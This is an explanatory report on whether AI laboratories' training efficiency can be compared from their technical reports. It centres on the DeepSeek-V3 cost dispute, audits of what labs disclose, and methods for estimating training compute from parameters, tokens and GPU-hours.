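# Can AI laboratories' training efficiency be compared from their published papers?

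## The dispute over training efficiency and the terms it needs

Training efficiency is the amount of capability an AI laboratory gets from the resources it uses to train a model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the main resource is computation, done by thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Two laboratories can use the same resources and produce models of very different ability, because one has better methods, cleaner data or software that keeps its chips busier. Efficiency also matters politically, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and an efficient laboratory can do more with the chips it has. But most laboratories publish little about their training, and much of what outsiders know comes from the laboratories' papers about their own products.

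### The dispute of January 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that began inside a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became a separate company in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that anyone can download. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training time as 2.788 million chip-hours and the cost as $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour per chip. V3 did about as well on the report's tests as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models of the American laboratories OpenAI and Anthropic. The wider public took notice only after DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, on 20 January 2025.

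A week later investors sold technology shares. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost $593 billion in market value on Monday 27 January, the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, as Reuters (2025) reported in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. The BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* attributed the sell-off largely to the model's low cost and said DeepSeek had built "this latest model" for $5.6 million, but that was the cost of V3. Epoch AI estimated from the published details that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek later put that cost at $294,000, according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

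Many people concluded from these numbers that Chinese laboratories must train more efficiently than American ones, since one had matched them for a small fraction of the money. Kathleen Brooks, an analyst quoted in the Bangkok Post's *Nvidia loses $500 bn in value*, asked whether China could do it "better, quicker and more cost effectively than the US". Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) made a narrower argument in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They compared V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that the American company Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance. They took the gap as a sign that better algorithms could go on raising capability even if computing power stopped growing. The $6 million figure was still in use in June 2026, when Ngai and Leung repeated it in *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* and wrote that Chinese firms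 often get more output from each unit of capital.

DeepSeek warned in its report that the figure leaves out the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments". An ablation is a test in which researchers remove one component of a system to learn what it contributes. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Nathan Lambert therefore blamed the public's reading of the number rather than the company. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run, and that it was unfair to compare its cost with the hundreds of millions of dollars American firms spend. He also said that the figure omitted post-training, which is not quite right, because DeepSeek's breakdown includes a small amount of it, though nothing for R1.

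Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Much of the dispute was over what the $6 million measured. DeepSeek had reported the cost of one training run, but many people compared it with the cost of running an American laboratory.

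### How a laboratory makes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the laboratory feeds the model a very large amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting each next token. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. The model's average error on text it has not seen is the *pretraining loss*, and the exponential of that loss is *perplexity*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as the step that creates a model's general ability, and the later techniques as ways of drawing that ability out.

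Those later techniques make up *post-training*. In fine-tuning, the laboratory trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some laboratories also use *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek did this when it used a model from its own R1 series to improve V3's reasoning.

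Researchers measure *compute*, the amount of arithmetic involved, in FLOP, which are single operations such as one addition or one multiplication. They measure chip time in *GPU-hours*. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, and one GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000 more, and post-training only 5,000, so pretraining accounted for nearly 96% of the GPU-hours. That was normal for a model of 2024, but Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were already working to raise spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. A comparison of pretraining alone becomes less complete as that spending grows.

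A model's *final run* is all the training that produced the released version. Before the final run, a laboratory trains many smaller models to try out ideas, and some of its large runs fail. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), most of the compute that AI companies buy goes into this experimental work, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leading American ones.

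A *technical report* is a paper that a laboratory publishes about a model it has released. DeepSeek's report on V3 is unusually detailed, covering the design, chips, data, training settings and test results. The laboratory chooses what goes in, and readers can verify only part of it. V3 is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and count them. Outsiders cannot count the training tokens, as Amodei noted, because DeepSeek did not release its training data. They could do so for a *fully open* model, which comes with its data and training code so that others can repeat the work. For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude, the parameters are secret too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, remarked when he published his company's pretraining loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories seldom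 share this measure, though they use it every day to judge their own progress.

### Why compute and capability go together

A larger model can store more patterns, and more text gives it more examples to learn from. Both require more arithmetic. Researchers have found that when a laboratory increases the two together, results improve smoothly and predictably. This pattern is called a scaling law. In a made-up example from Amodei, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

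Real data show the same kind of relation. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. They found that ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, after allowing for the developer and the release date. That would raise a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses, from 50% to about 69%, or from 20% to about 36%.

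A low training cost is not evidence of efficiency unless one also knows how good the model is, because any laboratory can train a weak model cheaply. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 was striking only because V3 scored so close to models that had presumably cost much more to train.

### Four things that people call efficiency

*Capability per FLOP* is how good a model a laboratory gets from a given amount of arithmetic in the final training run. It depends on the model's design, the quality of the data and the training method. Of the common measures, it is the closest to what people mean when they credit a laboratory with better ideas, and most arguments about who has the better algorithms are about this measure.

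*Money per final run* also depends on the price of chips and electricity. DeepSeek's report assumes a rent of $2 an hour for each chip; at $3, the same run would cost $8.4 million. Ngai and Leung list cheaper electricity, discounted land and local subsidies among the advantages of data centres in China. These would lower the bill for a training run even if the laboratory's training methods did not improve.

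*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI put V3's utilisation at around 23%, which it called unspectacular, and attributed the low figure to the model's design. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that its 671 billion parameters are divided into many separate blocks and only 37 billion are used for any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic, but it forces chips that hold different blocks to keep exchanging data. The same design can therefore raise capability per FLOP and lower utilisation. GPU-hours combine these two quantities, so the elevenfold difference between 2.788 million and 30.84 million hours doesn't show how much comes from better training methods and how much from busier chips.

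*Total development compute* adds the experiments and the failed runs to the final run. Published papers contain almost no figures for it, and outside estimates are rough. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, for a fleet of around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Amodei also thought that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories, but he relied on the same chip count, so the two opinions are not independent. The $1.6 billion covers more than V3, because DeepSeek shares the fleet with High-Flyer and uses it to serve customers and to develop other models. Dividing research among models is difficult even with full access. For example, V3's method of compressing the model's working memory came from V2, and a later model may use it too. Anthropic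 has begun to publish some figures on how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Laboratories A and B each train a model that scores 70% on the same test, using chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | More efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
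| Compute of the final run | 3.6×10^24 FLOP | 7.2×10^24 FLOP | A |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% | B |
| GPU-hours of the final run | 5 million | 5 million | equal |
| Price of a GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.50 | |
| Money for the final run | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | A |
| Experiments and failed runs | 32.4×10^24 FLOP | 14.4×10^24 FLOP | |
| Total development compute | 36×10^24 FLOP | 21.6×10^24 FLOP | B |

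Laboratory A's training method needs half as much arithmetic as laboratory B's to reach the same score. B does twice as much arithmetic per GPU-hour, so both runs take 5 million GPU-hours, and a reader who knew only the hours would judge them equally efficient. A's run is cheaper because A pays less for its chips. But A also needed many more experiments to find its method and used two thirds more compute than B over the whole project, so either laboratory could truthfully claim to be the more efficient one.

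### The compute multiplier

Dividing a model's score by its compute is a poor measure of capability per FLOP because it always favors the smallest model. In Amodei's illustration, the $1 million model scores 20 points per million dollars, the $10 million model 4 and the $100 million model 0.6, although the training method is the same for all three.

The remedy is to hold capability fixed and compare the compute. The *compute multiplier* of one developer over another is how many times less compute it needs to reach the same capability:

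multiplier of A over B at score S = (compute B needs to reach S) ÷ (compute A needs to reach S)

If two models get equal scores, and one laboratory used 3×10^24 FLOP in its final run and the other 3×10^25, the first laboratory has a multiplier of 3×10^25 ÷ 3×10^24 = 10 over the second. In the table above, A has a multiplier of 2 over B. The multiplier may differ at another score. Some innovations save more compute in larger runs, as Epoch AI observes of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, so a multiplier of 10 between two modest models may not hold between two much larger ones.

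Amodei uses the term a little differently. He applies it to single ideas inside a laboratory, and says companies regularly find small ones worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes one worth 2 and occasionally one worth 10. He also counts in dollars, so a new generation of chips has the same effect as a better algorithm. This report counts in FLOP, which removes the chips and their prices from the comparison.

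Release dates matter a great deal because training across the field keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. If the cheaper model in the worked case came out a year after the other, ordinary progress would account for a factor of six, leaving only 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, to credit to the laboratory. Amodei relied mainly on this argument in his reply to the excitement over V3. He guessed that costs fall about fourfold a year, judged V3 to be about twofold behind the American models on the scaling curve, and concluded that a training cost eight times lower than theirs would be "totally normal". If his "few" tens of millions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's cost was about four to nine times lower, which is roughly the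 gap his trend predicts or a smaller one. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and did not publish the exact cost, so this comparison depends on his word.

The result can also reverse depending on which laboratory DeepSeek is compared with. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 3 70B used about twice as much compute as V3 and did significantly worse on benchmarks, which gives DeepSeek a multiplier of more than two over Meta. Yet Epoch AI's best guess in the same analysis was that DeepSeek was about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. Both statements can be true, and neither settles whether Chinese laboratories are more efficient than American ones.

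Researchers disagree about how well published papers can be used to compare training efficiency. Some think papers allow a rough ranking of laboratories, and Mertens and colleagues have attempted one by estimating from public data how efficiently each of ten large developers uses its compute. Others think papers give only bounds, which can be far apart when a single setting is missing. For example, DeepSeek did not state how many questions it used in each step of R1's reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had to assume a number, and a plausible alternative would halve its estimate. Patel and colleagues are the most sceptical. They think papers are misleading because laboratories disclose selectively, and they believe DeepSeek deliberately left R1's compute out of its paper.

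## Checking what each laboratory's reports disclose

Epoch AI's estimate for R1 was uncertain by a factor of two because one setting was missing, so anyone comparing laboratories first needs to find out which numbers each one has published.

### The numbers a comparison needs

Outsiders can estimate pretraining compute from the number of *active parameters* (the ones the model uses for each token) and the number of tokens in the training run. They can also estimate it from the type and number of chips and how long they ran. If a laboratory publishes the information for both estimates, readers can check one against the other.

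Outsiders need separate figures for post-training. For reinforcement learning, these include at least the number of problems the model worked on, the number of answers it wrote to each and the length of those answers. Outsiders also need to know whether the model learned from a teacher model, because the student's total leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. Benchmark scores are hard to compare without the test settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the answer length allowed.

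The table below applies this list to DeepSeek-V3 and to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models that the company presented in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| What a comparison needs | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Type and number of training chips | given | not given |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | not given |
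| Post-training compute | 5,000 GPU-hours | not given |
| Reinforcement learning tasks | no number of problems | method and subject areas, but no number of problems |
| Teacher models | one from the R1 series | more than ten, all trained by DeepSeek |
| Evaluation settings | limit on answer length | prompts, sampling settings, limits on length and steps |

V4's report is more than 50 pages long and includes the learning rate, the batch size and the schedule by which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts. It also gives the time that some features add. A new type of connection between layers adds 6.7% to one stage of processing, and a technique that steadies the training adds about 20% while it is switched on. But the chapters on training never give the total time, so a reader can't convert these percentages into GPU-hours.

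The missing post-training figures matter more for V4 than for V3. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of these specialists. All of this work is part of the compute used to train V4, but the report has no compute figure for any of it.

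Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has also been selective. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters out of 1 trillion, and 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens. The company's post announcing the next model, *Kimi K3* (2026), left the details of training to a later technical report. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, that report gave the active parameters as 104.2 billion out of 2.78 trillion. Moonshot also claimed at launch that its training had become about 2.5 times as efficient since K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. This compute multiplier is relative to the company's own earlier model, so readers can't use it to compare Moonshot with DeepSeek or Meta unless they also know how efficient K2 was.

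A published token count may not mean the same thing in two reports, because each laboratory cuts text into tokens in its own way. The tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) are unusually long, since one can cover several words. Its developers trained the model on 12.5 trillion of them and calculate that the same text would make more than 15 trillion tokens under any other tokenizer they compared. The 12.5 trillion figure is the right one for estimating compute, because the chips process the model's own tokens, but the larger figure, which is at least 20% higher, should be used to compare how much text the model learned from.

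### How often the numbers appear

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. It found that 29 gave the number of pretraining tokens, 12 gave the compute, and only two described the mixture of training data well enough for someone else to rebuild it. One report, on OLMoE, gave all three. Its developers trained the model on 5.133 trillion tokens, using 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about 10 days, or roughly 61,000 GPU-hours.

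Twenty-two of the 40 reports copied some or all of their rivals' test scores from other documents, and only eight reran the rival models under one set of conditions. DeepSeek reran some rival models for its V4 report, but left some entries blank for two Chinese competitors, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, because their online services were too busy to process its requests.

Language models coded the papers in this survey, and no person has yet checked their work. The two main coders agreed well on tokens and compute but poorly on the data mixture, so the count of two is uncertain. The sample probably also makes disclosure look more common than it is. Türkoğlu drew it from papers linked in the documentation of a widely used software library from the company Hugging Face, and 80 of the library's 171 language-model designs link to no paper.

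### Islam and Zaman's audit

In the most detailed check of individual releases, *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria, all about pretraining. Seven criteria cover where the data came from, three cover how the developer processed it, five cover its size and make-up, and four cover compute. The other five cover the training method, code release, any models the release was built from, and overlap between training data and test questions. A release earns one point for each criterion it meets. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both authors then checked every one against the documents.

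The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19 points out of 24, and none scored above 10. The 14 fully open releases averaged 16.07, and none scored below 14. Part of this gap arises because some criteria cover training code and data, which every fully open release includes by definition.

DeepSeek's scores fell over time. Its first three entries scored 6 points each, V3 scored 5, V3.2 scored 4 and V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, scored 3. V3 gained a point for chips but lost two for data processing. V3.2 lost the point for chips, and V4-Flash lost the point for stating whether the model came from an earlier one.

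DeepSeek wasn't alone in this. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same model family, and scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. Llama's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. Meta's first Llama report lists seven data sources with their shares, such as 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Llama 3.1 report gives only broad categories, such as 50% general knowledge.

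Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for training compute, which is the worst result for anyone who wants to compare efficiency. Both are fully open. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, and Cerebras-GPT comes from a chip company. Thirty-seven releases met the criterion for the amount of training data, and 19 met the one for the type and number of chips. None met the criterion for train–test overlap, the number of test questions that also occur in the training data. Such overlap can raise a model's score without making the model more capable.

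The table shows some of the audit's judgements on six recent releases. Qwen is the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Criterion met? | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Type and number of chips | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Elapsed time and chip-hours | no | no | no | no | no | no |
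| Compute, with how it was measured | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Models it was built from | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Data described well enough to rebuild | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Training code | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Overlap with every test reported | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Points out of 24 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 17 |

A "no" here often means that the developer published part of the answer. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP for pretraining, but it scored zero for compute because Meta didn't explain how it measured or estimated the figure. The report also scored zero for its overlap check, which covers the main tests, because the criterion requires a check for every test. DeepSeek published V3's GPU-hours, which are some of the most useful numbers anyone has released for comparing efficiency, and still scored zero on both time and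 compute. Türkoğlu asked only whether a report gave the compute, and 30% did, compared with the 5% that met the stricter test here. The samples differ, but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap.

The total score is also a poor guide for this purpose, because it counts a point for data licence terms as much as a point for compute. On the first five rows of the table, which are the most relevant to training efficiency, DeepSeek-V3 gets three points, V4-Flash gets one, and OLMo 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and V3.2 get two each. V3's documents therefore include more of the relevant numbers than OLMo 3's, even though V3 scores 5 points overall and OLMo 3 scores 17. OLMo 3 is still the easier model to study, since anyone can download its data and code and work out much of what its report omits.

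A laboratory can also lose a point without having started to hide anything, because Islam and Zaman counted earlier documents only if the developer had stated that they still applied. If DeepSeek had trained V3.2 on the same chips as V3 but not repeated that fact, the score would still have dropped.

The audit also covers nothing after pretraining, so it can't show that DeepSeek has published no compute figure for the specialist models behind V4, or whether any other laboratory has disclosed more. It leaves out closed models too.

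### The closed laboratories

The best source on what each laboratory discloses is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from which Islam and Zaman took their criteria. It scores each company on its leading model, using criteria that range from training data to the rules for users. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 criteria. The average was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

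Thirty-four of the criteria concern what went into the model, including data, compute, methods and cost. The average on these was 9.2 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three, so public information was inadequate on at least 31 of the 34 criteria for each of o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The checklist for these models would be almost empty above the last row. That row would have entries because most companies publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often explain little about how they ran the tests, and that none adequately reported train–test overlap.

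The average had been 58 a year earlier, but it fell partly because the researchers replaced more than half of the criteria for 2025, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6×10^23 FLOP, but gave no figure in 2025.

The scores also depend on how much effort each company made to take part. Seven companies wrote their own submissions, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All 13 could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company may therefore have a low score because it didn't take part or because it refused to answer. But OpenAI wrote its own submission, so its low result on data and compute is less likely to be due to lack of effort.

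### Why laboratories keep numbers back

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave the best-known explanation for withholding training details. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method.

Competition is a good reason to withhold methods and data, but a weaker reason to withhold compute totals. A rival who learns that a run took 3×10^25 FLOP knows roughly how much to spend, but not how to get the same result. Meta published its total for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek received a great deal of favourable attention for publishing its GPU-hours for V3. The safety argument has the same weakness, because a compute total gives little information about how to build a model. However, outsiders who know the total and can test the model, including investors and competitors, can judge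 how efficient the company is, which it may want to keep private.

Companies that turned down Wan and colleagues' invitation gave other reasons. One said that it didn't regard itself as an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The third reason is hard to accept, because the three companies with the highest scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Contracts are a better reason for not disclosing. A cloud provider may hold the figures for energy use, or a data supplier may forbid its customer to reveal the terms, and companies that explain this generally receive credit in the index.

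Copyright law gives companies a reason not to disclose their training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a developer that publishes a full list of its sources may help future plaintiffs. American export controls may give Chinese laboratories a similar reason not to disclose their chips, but DeepSeek's documents don't establish that this is why its later reports no longer mention its chips.

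Some information is missing from the reports because nobody produced it. Laboratories often credit a new design feature with saving compute or improving the model. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims to a new design or training method in the 40 reports, and only 19 came with an ablation that kept the model's size and data the same. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards mentioned more than one training run or gave the spread of results between runs. Türkoğlu suspects that developers would rather use the compute for the model they are going to release. As a result, a reader can know exactly what a laboratory did without knowing which part of it saved compute.

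### Openness and country

Most of the strong models documented well enough to estimate their training efficiency are Chinese. When DeepSeek tested V4, the leading open rivals it named were Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, both Chinese. The American models in the comparison were closed ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind the best of these in reasoning.

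The well-documented laboratories are the ones that release their models, whether American or Chinese. In Islam and Zaman's open-weight group, the ten releases from American companies (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi) average 6.2 points and the ten from Chinese companies (DeepSeek and Qwen) average 4.6. Wan and colleagues also found that American companies scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they said more about how people may use their models. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 23 releases, found the same split between open and closed models in disclosure about languages, with open-weight models averaging 2.47 points out of 5 and closed ones 0.75.

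The lack of published training details for closed models is a serious problem for comparing countries. Outsiders can include some of China's best models in a comparison, but for the United States they have to choose between Meta's older open-weight models, fully open research models that are often much smaller, such as the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Marin models, and guesses about closed models. Published papers won't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic trains more or less efficiently than other laboratories. If either is the most efficient, the United States will look less efficient than it is.

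Within each country, the laboratories also choose when to publish. DeepSeek reported its GPU-hours for V3, when the number was strikingly low, but gave none in its account of training V4. The omission doesn't show that V4 took a lot of compute for its quality, because the company may have had other reasons for it. But the figures that laboratories volunteer are likely to include more good results than bad ones. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues probably compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B partly because Meta had published its GPU-hours and the American companies with the strongest models had not.

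## Estimating the compute of a training run from a report

Most technical reports don't give the training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it, either from the number of active parameters and training tokens or from the number of chips and how long they ran. DeepSeek published both sets of numbers for V3, so readers can try both methods on the same run.

### Counting the arithmetic

For each token of training text, the chips go through the model in two directions. In the forward pass they calculate the model's prediction, and each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. In the backward pass they work out how to change the parameters so that the prediction would have been better. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the chips have to trace the error back through every layer and also calculate the change to each parameter.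 The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per active parameter, and the total is 6:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For V3, the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.29×10^24 FLOP. The same calculation gives 2.98×10^24 for Kimi K2 and 9.7×10^24 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about three times the V3 figure.

This token method leaves out some arithmetic, mainly attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, because that work grows with the length of the text. V3's attention takes unusually many operations. When V3 is writing, attention needs as many operations as the parameters do once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, as Epoch AI calculated, whereas for Llama 3 70B that point comes at around 50,000. In training, the chips can do the same step with fewer operations, so the error for pretraining is small. The error is larger for reinforcement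 learning, where the model writes long answers.

### Counting the chips' time

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ number of chips × seconds of running time × peak speed × utilisation

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for the Chinese market. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, each trillion tokens took 3.7 days, so pretraining on 14.8 trillion took about 55 days. That is 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. Epoch AI put the peak speed of an H800 at 1.5×10^15 FLOP per second, so the chips could have done 1.44×10^25 FLOP at peak speed throughout. At 23% utilisation they did 3.3×10^24 FLOP, the same as the token method gives.

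However, Epoch AI had no separate measurement of the 23%. It divided the result of the token method by what the chips could have done at full speed, so the two estimates were bound to agree. The comparison is still a check, because the division could have given an impossible answer. If DeepSeek had claimed to train V3 in 500,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at 122% of their peak speed, and readers would have known the claim was false.

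Many sceptics suspected that DeepSeek had used far more chip time than it reported, but Epoch AI found this implausible and thought the published hours were, if anything, high for such a model. If the true figure were five times higher, utilisation would have been under 5%, which would be very poor for a team that wrote its own software to keep the chips busy.

This check tests only the speed of the training, not its length. DeepSeek's total is exactly 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8, so the company probably calculated it from the training speed. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens, the number of operations and the GPU-hours would both double, and utilisation would still be 23%. The evidence for the length is weaker. Epoch AI accepted 14.8 trillion tokens because other models of this size had used similar amounts, and Kimi K2, published later, used a similar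 15.5 trillion.

Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3, almost entirely because its training needed 11.6 times as many operations. The chips ran at about the same rate. Meta's 3.8×10^25 FLOP over 30.84 million GPU-hours is about 3.4×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, and V3's pretraining comes to the same figure. DeepSeek needed less chip time because its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. The rates may match slightly less closely than these figures suggest, because Meta's hours may include some work that its FLOP figure leaves out.

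### Mixture-of-experts models and low precision

Both methods are easy to misuse on a model like V3. The table shows three mistakes a reader could make with DeepSeek's own numbers.

| Mistake | Estimate for V3 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Counting all 671 billion parameters in the token method | 6.0×10^25 FLOP | 18 times too high |
| Assuming 35% utilisation | 5.0×10^24 FLOP | 1.5 times too high |
| Using the chip's 16-bit peak speed at 23% utilisation | 1.6×10^24 FLOP | half the right figure |

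Comparing the two methods reveals the parameter mistake, because 6.0×10^25 FLOP would have required the chips to run at more than four times their peak speed. A reader who has only the token count and the total number of parameters cannot make this check.

The utilisation mistake is harder to notice. Meta trained Llama at about 35% of the H100's peak speed in the format it used, but this may be a poor guess for a mixture-of-experts model, which loses more time to communication. In each of 58 layers of DeepSeek's V3, the chips send 7,168 numbers per token to each of eight experts. Epoch AI calculated that over the whole run this step would move about 10^20 bytes and take more than 11 days on the slower of the cluster's two networks. The other communication steps could bring the total above the 55 days the run took. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by having the chips exchange data while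 they calculated, and by sending each token to at most four of the eight-chip machines.

The precision mistake comes from the way chips store numbers. An H800 can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, about twice as fast, with less exact 8-bit numbers (FP8). DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and several other parts in 16 or 32 bits, so no single peak speed is quite right for the run. Measured against the 16-bit peak, the same run would have a utilisation of 46%. The model of chip matters too. Epoch AI assumed the slower version of the H800, but DeepSeek describes machines with eight chips joined by Nvidia's NVSwitch, which fits the faster version. That version has an FP8 peak of about 2×10^15 operations per second, which would bring utilisation down to about 17%.

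None of this changes the token method's estimate of 3.3×10^24 FLOP, so that method is the better one whenever a laboratory publishes the inputs. The number format does change how much chip time each FLOP takes. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each to compare the formats, and the pretraining loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16 bits. An FP8 operation therefore contributed about as much to training as a 16-bit one, in about half the chip time. Two laboratories with the same FLOP total can differ by up to a factor of two in the chips they need, even at equal utilisation.

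### From GPU-hours to dollars

Calculating V3's cost doesn't require a FLOP estimate. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get $5.576 million. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of this, the extension to longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

DeepSeek didn't pay this rent, because it used its own cluster. The figure is closer to what a customer with the same software and the final training recipe would have paid a cloud company to repeat the run. It leaves out salaries and overheads, as well as the research and experiments that DeepSeek said it had excluded. It also leaves out the compute for the R1-series model whose outputs DeepSeek used to train V3, unless that work falls within the 5,000 hours of post-training, which seems unlikely.

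### Testing the estimate for R1

For R1, outsiders first had to guess and could later compare the guess with the answer. The first stage of R1's training produced R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no compute for this stage, so Epoch AI reconstructed it by counting the tokens that the model wrote. It used 8 FLOP per parameter for each token in place of 6, to allow for V3's heavy attention:

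8,000 steps × 65,536 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6×10^23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1×10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million assuming the same GPU utilisation as DeepSeek-V3's training. It read the number of steps and the average answer length from charts in the R1 paper. It took the number of answers per step, 65,536 (1,024 questions with 64 answers each), from an earlier DeepSeek project, and named this as its largest source of uncertainty.

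The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, includes the missing settings. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 128 times as many.

| First stage of R1's training | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in each step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
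| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Compute, at 4,000 tokens an answer | 6.1×10^23 FLOP | about 6×10^21 FLOP |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |
| Utilisation | 23% | about 1% |

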